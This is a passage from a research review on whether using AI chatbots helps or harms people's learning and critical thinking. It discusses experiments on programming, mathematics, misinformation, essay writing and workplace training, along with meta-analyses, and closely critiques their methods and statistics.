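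Users also need to know what the label means. In interviews with eight people, some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from a source. One woman said of a very confident chatbot, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". If she read "85%" this way and the label was accurate, she would check none of the answers that carried it, though about 15 in every 100 would be wrong.

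## Tests taken afterwards without the AI

A confidence label can help a user decide whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't make her better at judging the next one on her own. Researchers find out what people have learned by testing them without the AI. Work done with a chatbot is a poor substitute for such a test, because a student can hand in a good essay or a working program that she hardly understands.

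In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students wrote code with or without ChatGPT and then tried to recall a line of what they had submitted. Of the 26 who worked without AI, 22 recalled a line accurately, compared with 14 of the 29 who used ChatGPT. On one task, the students without AI also worked nearly twice as long, so some of the difference may come from the extra time.

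Someone who learns nothing from the AI's first hundred answers is no better able to question the next one, though forgetting them is harmless if she will never need the knowledge again.

### Spotting false news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether talking to an AI teaches people to recognise false news. They recruited 105 people and analysed the 67 who completed three sessions over four weeks and passed the attention checks. In each session, people first judged four headlines with pictures, two real and two fabricated. They then discussed the same four with GPT-4o, which searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right verdict. Finally, they judged new items alone.

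Accuracy was about 21 percentage points higher after the discussions than before them. People gave up a wrong verdict in 81% of conversations and a right one in about 1%. These figures don't show that people judged the AI's answers well, because the researchers had removed the 6 of 55 items that the AI got wrong, so agreeing with it was always correct.

The benefit did not carry over to new items. Accuracy on these items after the discussions was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session, almost entirely because people missed more of the fabricated ones. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance.

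It is fairly clear that people did not learn to spot false news, but uncertain whether the AI made them worse at it. A lasting loss of skill should also have shown up clearly at the start of the next session. Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence on the AI may explain part of the decline, and acknowledge that they had no comparison group without AI. Such a group might have become just as bored, or found the later items just as hard.

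The researchers also had an AI model classify the chatbot's conversational strategies. According to MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, people tended to do worse alone when the chatbot had immediately given away the answer, and better when it had guided them with questions. For the judgements people made at the start of the sessions, the paper gives correlations with accuracy on fabricated items of −0.31 for immediately giving away the answer and 0.46 for asking guiding questions. For judgements after the discussion, the correlation for guiding questions was 0.29.

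Poor judgement could easily have led to the directive replies, rather than the other way round. The chatbot received each person's verdict before it wrote anything, and its instructions were to persuade people who were wrong and reinforce the view of people who were right. Someone who kept mistaking fabricated news for real news would therefore need correcting more often, and a correction is likely to begin with the answer.

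The team also examined up to 21 strategies at three points in the sessions, so about three correlations could look significant by chance. Questions did not always go with better results, since people tended to do worse afterwards when the chatbot asked how confident they were (−0.42).

### Learning a programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did include a comparison group. They randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups of 26 and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Both groups had written instructions and web search, and one also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

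The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point test, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. The effect size is *d* = 0.74, but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group was also about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

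The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks (a median of three, compared with one for the AI group) and had to fix them themselves. So the AI group fell furthest behind in the skill they would need to catch a mistake in AI-written code. Some of them wrote afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

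Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee, so they had little reason to study the library. These conditions are realistic for a programmer with a deadline, but less so for a student preparing for an exam.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next, about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In online experiments that only ask people not to use AI, some of the supposedly unaided participants may be using it.

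From the recordings, the researchers distinguished six ways of using the assistant.

| What people did | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from the AI, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
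| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The people in the last row sent between 5 and 15 messages, took the longest and learned the least. If engagement were measured by counting messages, they would probably have ranked near the top. The two people in the first row worked almost exactly like those who delegated everything, but then asked about the code they had received.

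The study randomised only whether people had the assistant. Those who had it chose how to use it, and Anthropic says this part of the analysis does not establish cause. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%.

That difference of 37 points is suspiciously large. The published effect size implies that scores had a standard deviation of about 21 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, splitting people into a higher-scoring half and a lower-scoring half would produce a difference of about 33 points. The six patterns therefore separate high and low scorers about as well as the scores themselves would, and would probably do so less well in a new group of programmers.

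### Practice and exams in school mathematics

Researchers can test whether the style of help matters by assigning it instead of letting people choose. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that did this with GPT-4, a model from 2023. The trial took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute sessions, students practised with only their textbooks and notes, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer. They then took an exam without AI. The table shows the results relative to the students who practised without AI, as reported in KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*.

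| | Practice problems solved | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both chatbots were helping. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a course on mathematical proofs, where an AI tutor raised homework scores but not exam scores.

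Since the students did not choose their chatbot, the difference between the two versions can't come from more able students preferring hints. The version that gave hints avoided the harm of the ordinary chatbot, but students who had used it did no better on the exam than those who had practised alone.

Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, but this doesn't seem to fix the problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with GPT-5, which had the solution to every problem and gave it to anyone who asked. After 10 to 15 minutes, they removed the AI without warning.

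In the largest experiment, with 585 people after exclusions, those who had just lost the AI solved 71% of the last three fraction problems, compared with 77% for those who had never had it. In a reading comprehension experiment, the figures were 76% and 89%. Another fractions experiment produced a larger gap (57% and 74%), but its exclusion rules removed 43 of the 163 participants without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. Weak participants could pass the entry requirement by copying the AI's answers, so the AI group probably contained more of them.

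People who had lost the AI also skipped more questions, though in the largest experiment this difference could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as reduced persistence. Some people may instead have skipped questions out of annoyance, since they had just lost a useful tool and their pay did not depend on right answers. The researchers tried to allow for this by giving the comparison groups a sidebar that also disappeared, but it contained only worked examples or general tips, which people are unlikely to have missed as much.

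### Why some experiments find a gain

Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. At an American college, 211 students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI, and most of that group used GPT-4o.

On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the group without earlier AI access answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access added 7.2 percentage points. On a second test a week later, the group without access averaged 50.0%, and access added 3.9 points, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students with access broke the rules more often during the first test, which Contractor and Reyes estimate could account for about a fifth of the immediate gain. Nobody broke the rules during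 the second test. Contractor and Reyes also averaged 14 other experiments with students and found a gain from AI of 0.19 standard deviations.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why AI sometimes helps and sometimes harms. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and rewarded correct test answers with lottery tickets, whereas Shen and Tamkin told people to hurry. Contractor and Reyes's students also studied for about 33 minutes whether or not they had AI. Those with AI did not use it to finish early, but spent less of the time writing and more of it reading and searching.

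The tests also differed. A chatbot's explanation can teach a student why gene editing sometimes cuts DNA in the wrong place, and a multiple-choice test will measure this knowledge. Solving fractions or finding errors in code takes practice, which students can easily miss if the AI does the work for them. None of these experiments varied the reward, the study time and the kind of test separately, so we can't tell which matters most.

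### Do people remember more because they use AI actively?

The students who had AI do the work show most clearly why researchers need an unaided test. Contractor and Reyes classed seven students as having used ChatGPT only to do the work for them. Graders rated their essays 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, the same seven each wrote another essay without AI, and these essays were rated 0.14 standard deviations below those of the comparison group. The 46 students who used ChatGPT only for explanations and feedback scored 0.09 standard deviations above the comparison group at first and 0.23 above it a week later.

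Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their largest experiment. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarifications. However, the people who asked for hints may have been more able or motivated, and would have done better anyway.

The same experiment shows how strong this kind of selection can be. Another 37 people had access to the AI but said they had not used it, and the chat records largely confirm this. They later solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for the group that never had access. The AI can hardly have caused this difference, since almost nobody in either group used it. People who choose not to use an available AI are evidently better at fractions, or try harder. The 12-point gap is as large as the one between the people who asked for answers and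 the group without AI.

Liu and colleagues point out that all these groups had similar pretest scores. But the pretest had three easy problems, and it also didn't predict that the 37 non-users would do so well.

Active users do not always start with more knowledge, though. In the essay experiment, the seven students who had ChatGPT do the work had answered 43% of the questions correctly before they started, compared with 27% for those who used it for explanations, yet they seem to have retained less. This is weak evidence, because it rests on only seven students and five questions. These students also tended to spend less time on the task, so they may have been less motivated.

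Experiments that steer people towards one way of using a chatbot avoid the problem. Contractor and Reyes identified six such experiments that used the same underlying tool and tested people afterwards. The table compares the steered learners' results with those of learners who used the tool freely or in its ordinary form.

| How the researchers steered people | Effect on later unaided scores |
|---|---|
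| A tutor that withheld answers (Bastani and colleagues) | +0.18 standard deviations |
| A requirement to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Written guidance, in one experiment | +0.22 |
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Written guidance, in another experiment | No gain in exam scores |
| A tutor that guided students step by step | No clear difference from ChatGPT |

Four of the six found a benefit, so active use probably causes people to retain more. But the tutor in the mathematics trial also gave hints designed by teachers, and better hints could help even a student who puts in no extra effort. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a newer trial in British classrooms, which compared a supervised AI tutor with human tutors and pre-written hints. That trial can't separate these explanations because it had no group with an ordinary chatbot.

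The written guidance reduced how often students pasted in whole questions but did not raise their exam scores. If pasting were the main cause of poor learning, their scores should have improved. Some students may paste because they are not interested in the subject, and making them type the question doesn't change that. Engage-to-Unlock, the chatbot people had to unlock with an argument, also got its users to do more without making them better at finding flaws afterwards.

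In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles. Some could give up a small number of points to have a simulated AI reveal the position of one object. They made 6.7 requests on average when a request took fewer points and 3.3 when it took more. Between the first and last tests, both taken without AI, people who had never had help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those whose requests took more points and 1.32 for those whose requests took fewer. One would expect this order if help replaces practice, but the differences are too uncertain to establish it.

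In the same data, people who worked longer alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. This fits the idea that effort matters more than how often someone consults an AI. But people again chose how long to try, so those who persisted with a puzzle may already have been better learners.

The effect sizes suggest that much of the apparent benefit comes from selection. Shen and Tamkin's programmers chose their own way of working, and the difference between the high-scoring and low-scoring patterns was about 1.8 standard deviations. Three of the four successful steering experiments produced gains of about 0.2 standard deviations or less. Steering changes only some people's behaviour, so its effect on those people must be larger than the average. If it changed how one person in three used the chatbot, an average gain of 0.2 would mean a gain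 of 0.6 for each of them. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but only a third of the difference among the programmers.

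## Trials in courses and workplaces

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours at most, and the participants had little else to do. In a course or an office, people use AI for months, work to deadlines, and can ignore advice about how to use it. Laboratory effects could fade under these conditions or grow as habits form. Trials in courses and workplaces test this more directly, but researchers control much less in them, so a difference between two groups often has several possible causes.

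### Eleven weeks without guidance

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Unscaffolded GenAI Use on Pre-Service Teachers’ AI Readiness*, followed 52 trainee chemistry teachers in China through an eleven-week course on lesson planning. One class of 26 could use generative AI for its weekly reflection questions and lesson plans, but got no advice on how to use it. The other class had the same teacher and materials but had to do these tasks without AI.

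The trainees rated their own critical thinking before and after the course by scoring six statements from 1 to 5, including one about whether they consider if what they have learned is correct. The average went from 3.97 to 4.04 in the class with AI and from 4.09 to 4.05 in the class without it. Neither change was significant, and both classes ended at 4.05 after adjustment for starting scores.

The class with AI showed no sign of falling behind, so this result is not evidence that unguided AI use harms critical thinking. But the study was too small to rule out harm. With 26 people in each class, the true difference could be about half a standard deviation in either direction, which is larger than most of the gains researchers have achieved by steering learners towards active use.

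Self-ratings are also a crude measure. The trainees rated themselves at about 4 out of 5 at the start, which left little room for their scores to rise. A trainee who learns during the course how often a chatbot is wrong might even rate herself lower than before, because she has realised how little she used to check.

Such ratings can rise for reasons other than using AI in the course. In another questionnaire, the trainees rated how ready they were to use AI in their teaching. The average rose by 0.32 points in the class with AI and by 0.31 in the class that had to work without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that trainees in both classes had come across AI elsewhere. Without the second class, the researchers might have credited the whole increase to using AI in the course.

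The classes did differ in the lesson plans they wrote in the final week. The class with AI averaged 81.9 points and the class without it 86.5, after adjusting for earlier scores. The trainees with AI did worse even while they had it, unlike the school students who solved more practice problems with a chatbot and then did worse in the exam. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the class with AI spent its effort on prompts instead of the principles taught in the course, or that the AI's plans did not fit what the markers wanted.

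One of the two markers was the course teacher, and they marked the plans class by class, so they may have known which trainees had used AI. Zhang and colleagues also compared two existing classes instead of assigning trainees at random, so a difference in keenness between the classes could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Since nobody in the AI class wrote the final plan alone, we don't know whether these trainees had become worse at planning lessons or had only handed in worse plans.

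### Why the average classroom study finds a gain

Most published classroom studies are more favourable to AI. *Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Improve Students’ Higher-Order Thinking?* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2025) combined 59 results from 29 experiments and quasi-experiments (studies that compare groups without random assignment). Students taught with the help of AI scored on average 0.61 standard deviations higher than comparison groups on measures of critical thinking, creativity and problem-solving, which would put the average student taught with AI ahead of about 73% of the comparison group. For critical thinking alone, the difference was 0.69.

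The results vary far more than chance would explain. The published figures imply that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.43. If they follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within

0.61 ± 2 × 0.43,

or between about −0.25 and 1.5. About one in thirteen would be negative. A teacher who introduces AI into a course could therefore see a very large gain, no gain or a small loss.

Zhao and colleagues looked for patterns in this variation. Two characteristics made a significant difference.

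| | Number of results | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 weeks | 15 | 0.49 |
| 8 to 16 weeks | 31 | 0.76 |
| More than 16 weeks | 13 | 0.37 |
| Students good at managing their own learning | 31 | 0.86 |
| Students poor at managing their own learning | 25 | 0.28 |

They suggest that students need several weeks to learn to use the AI and start to depend on it after about four months. But long and short courses also differ in subject, students and teaching, and any of these differences could produce the same pattern. The trainee teachers' course was within the supposedly ideal range of lengths but produced no measurable gain in critical thinking.

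The difference between students who manage their own learning well and those who don't is larger. That gap makes sense if a chatbot mainly helps people who would plan and check their work anyway, although the comparison is also between different studies.

Guidance probably matters too. A meta-analysis by Liu and Aleisa found that college students benefited more from AI when they were taught how to use it than when they used it without guidance. *Associations between generative AI usage orientations and critical thinking disposition* (Yin, Gan and Zhao, 2026) describes a small chemistry study in which one group had to give an answer before the chatbot offered hints, a form of cognitive forcing. These students learned more chemistry and reported more higher-order thinking than students who had unrestricted access to ChatGPT.

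This could explain why the trainee teachers gained nothing from access alone. It also affects how to interpret the 0.61, because if a class gets AI together with guided questions and a new project, while the comparison class gets the usual lessons, the gain reflects the combined effect of all three.

The average may be too high as well. Zhao and colleagues did not require studies to test students without AI, or to use a test instead of a questionnaire. They excluded unpublished studies, which are more likely to have found no effect. They also treated the 59 results as independent, although the results came from only 29 studies, so the average is less certain than their range of 0.49 to 0.73 suggests. *Fostering Higher-Order Thinking with Generative AI*, a synthesis of 24 studies, reports nearly the same average (0.64), but it probably draws on many of the same experiments.

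Other syntheses also give reasons for caution. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (2025) found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects in two of its three areas. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026) estimates a gain of 0.50 in mathematics after allowing for unpublished results, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.72.

The best-known synthesis covered 51 studies of ChatGPT and reported large benefits, but Springer Nature retracted it on 22 April 2026 because of discrepancies in the analysis, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. Zhao and colleagues cite the synthesis but calculated their own average from individual experiments, so the retraction doesn't change that average.

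### A workflow for essays

A course in which teachers did provide guidance gives a better idea of what students do with it. Shakil, Denny and colleagues (2027), in *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing*, a report for a conference in February 2027, describe three years of a first-year computing course. Each year, students wrote two essays of 400 to 500 words on ethical questions, such as the use of AI in hiring. In 2024 and 2025, they could use AI as they liked if they disclosed it. In 2026, they had to follow a workflow:

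1. Write a complete draft without AI. It had to consider at least two affected groups, include a counterargument and mark the claims that needed evidence.
2. Ask an AI tool to refine the draft without rewriting it.
3. Accept suggestions that made the text clearer, and reject any that changed the argument.
4. Make the final edits and submit the essay with the draft, a list of references, a short reflection and a form disclosing any use of AI.

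Students who did not want to use AI could skip the steps that involved it, but still had to submit a draft. Anyone who left out the draft or the form got no marks.

About two thirds of students used AI in 2024 and in 2025, and 93% did in 2026. Because use hardly changed between the first two years, the new policy probably caused most of the increase. For the first essay, the share of AI users who brainstormed with it fell from 47% in 2025 to 15% in 2026, while the share who used it for grammar and style rose from 61% to 91%. Part of the fall in brainstorming may be underreporting, because the rules now banned brainstorming with AI before writing the draft.

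Markers judged that 81% of the first essays and 77% of the second showed critical engagement with AI. Among students who used AI, the figures were 88% and 83%. Students could show critical engagement by, for example, describing suggestions they had rejected or changed, or showing independent judgement in the final essay.

But the reflection carried a quarter of the marks, and students had to say how they had used AI and what had been least useful. So they had good reason to write exactly what the markers were looking for. The reflections are valuable for a teacher, who can now see the kind of silent judgement that Pete made about his lease. They don't show whether students thought more critically than in 2025, because nobody had assessed the earlier essays in this way. Shakil and colleagues also did not test whether different markers would reach the same verdict on the same essay.

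Among AI users, 93% said after the first essay that they had verified references, and 95% said so after the second. Shakil and colleagues treat these figures only as supporting evidence, because students may overstate how much they check. The assignment also required at least two references whether or not students used AI, so many students may have been checking sources they had found themselves rather than the AI's claims.

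More than 80% of AI users said they had rejected or changed some of the AI's suggestions. Their most common reason was to protect their own ideas or argument (39% of explanations for the first essay), followed by their personal style (20%). Only about a fifth mentioned factual errors or faulty citations. One student wrote, "It told me one of my sources was wrong. It wasn't." That student had caught a mistake, whereas most of the others had judged whether a suggestion suited their essay. Both are forms of critical engagement, but a student who is good at judging what suits an essay can still miss a false claim.

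Using AI made no clear difference to the marks. On the second essay in 2026, AI users averaged 14.8 out of 16 and non-users 14.5, and the difference could still be due to chance after adjusting for the first essay. The result for 2025 was similar. The workflow may still have improved the essays. Both groups had to write the draft and the reflection in 2026, so comparing them can't show what effect those steps had. Comparing 2026 with earlier years can't show this either, because the teachers had changed the topics and the marking scheme.

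A course report without random assignment can show that a workflow is practical for hundreds of students and that teachers' rules strongly affect whether students use AI. To find out whether the workflow makes students more critical, the teachers could randomly assign half the students to follow it and let the rest use AI freely. Every student would then get AI feedback on a draft, with the same error planted in the feedback, and the teachers could count how many students in each group repeat the error in their essays.

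### Accepting a suggestion for a reason

Students may edit an AI suggestion without thinking critically about it, so the high share of computing students who changed suggestions may not show careful thought. Lee and Yu examined the link between editing and critical thinking more closely. They built a chatbot to help 44 students, most of them studying for a master's degree in instructional technology, with their course projects. After making a suggestion, the chatbot asked students to say whether they would accept or adapt it and to write down why.

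Students who accepted the chatbot's suggestions were more satisfied with it than students who adapted them (averages of 4.63 and 4.14). They scored lower on a measure of how well they evaluated the chatbot's information (1.44 compared with 1.61), but this difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.65).

With so few students, this is weak evidence that the groups were equally critical. The published standard errors imply 16 acceptors and 28 adapters. The true difference could plausibly be anything from three quarters of a standard deviation in the adapters' favour to half a standard deviation in the acceptors' favour. A study this small could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.

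The students' written reasons are more informative. One student wrote that the suggestions they accepted had revealed areas for improvement and situations that might come up. Another compared the reply with the question and the course content before deciding how to use it. Accuracy was one of eight criteria that Lee and Yu identified across all the students. Others included whether an idea suited the students' audience, would work in practice or was too generic. A trainee teacher, for example, can reject an accurate suggestion because her pupils could not do the activity.

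Some reasons reveal very little, however. One student accepted replies because they were "appropriate and helpful", which could summarise a careful judgement or just satisfy the requirement to write something. People who have to give a reason will usually come up with one. Since every student had to explain their choices, the study also can't show whether the requirement made anyone more critical.

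Counting edits can therefore overstate or understate critical engagement, as it would with Pete and Omar. Yin and colleagues surveyed 430 Chinese students and found almost no correlation (−0.04) between a disposition to think critically and a tendency to delegate tasks to AI and use its output with little revision. A modest negative relationship appeared only when the researchers compared students who were similar in other ways, including how often the students asked AI for explanations or worked with it over several rounds.

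Editing AI text may still improve the work. Shakil and colleagues cite an online experiment in which people wrote better essays when they actively modified AI text, but not when they passively accepted it. This is a good reason to encourage editing, regardless of what the edits show about the writer's judgement.

### Prescribed steps and a new attitude at work

Employers can also tell people which steps to follow with AI, or try to change how they think about it. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. at a one-day training event. Everyone had access to Copilot, an AI assistant made by Microsoft, which employs all the researchers.

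In the first task, pairs of employees had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs could work however they liked. The others had to meet by video, discuss the plan and then have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. An AI model graded the plans.

| | Free use of Copilot | Prescribed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that produced a plan | 93 of 97 | 71 of 97 |
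| Average score out of 22 | 15.6 | 10.7 |
| Average length | 740 words | 454 words |

Pairs who were given prescribed steps got much worse results, but it is unclear how much of the gap the steps caused. The AI model gave longer plans higher scores, and adjusting for length reduces the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. The free-use pairs also all worked in the morning, while the others all worked in the afternoon. Farach and colleagues calculate that ordinary afternoon tiredness would explain less than half of the gap, but they acknowledge that technical or organisational problems in the afternoon session could have contributed.

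Many pairs did not follow the steps. Farach and colleagues had information on 62 of the afternoon pairs that produced a plan. Only 22 of these had met and used Copilot together as instructed, and they averaged 12.5 points. Another 23 had been unable to meet and averaged 12.3. The remaining 17 met but used Copilot separately, and averaged 9.8. If the steps had lowered scores, the pairs that followed them should have scored worst, but they scored slightly higher than the rest. These pairs may have been more capable or had fewer technical problems, so the comparison doesn't show that the steps helped either.

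The steps also did not require anyone to question Copilot's draft. They specified who would talk and when the AI would write, so the result is better evidence about the burden of coordinating two people in half an hour than about scaffolds for critical thinking. The essay workflow avoided this burden because students could follow it alone.

In the second task, each employee wrote a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. Beforehand, the morning group learned about Copilot's features. The afternoon group received training that presented AI as a "thought partner", compared it to a smart intern and let them practise refining its answers over several rounds.

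The afternoon group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the morning group 17.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because 68% of responses got full marks, Farach and colleagues then compared the share of people in each group with a perfect score. It was 77% in the afternoon group and 62% in the morning group, a significant difference, but the researchers chose this comparison after seeing how many scores were perfect.

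The percentages also leave out everyone who did not submit a response. Only 87 of the 194 people in the afternoon group submitted one, compared with 123 of 194 in the morning group. Of everyone assigned to each group, 35% of the afternoon group (67 people) and 39% of the morning group (76 people) got a perfect score, so the apparent advantage of the training disappears. Some of the afternoon group may have given up because the first task frustrated them, in which case this comparison understates the training's effect.

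Employers therefore can't use the experiment to decide whether to prescribe steps or to change attitudes, because the same people received both the steps and the new training and used them on different tasks. The afternoon group became more positive about AI between the two tasks, particularly about experimenting with it. But they had started the second task with less favourable views than the morning group, and Farach and colleagues think their views were probably just recovering from the first task.
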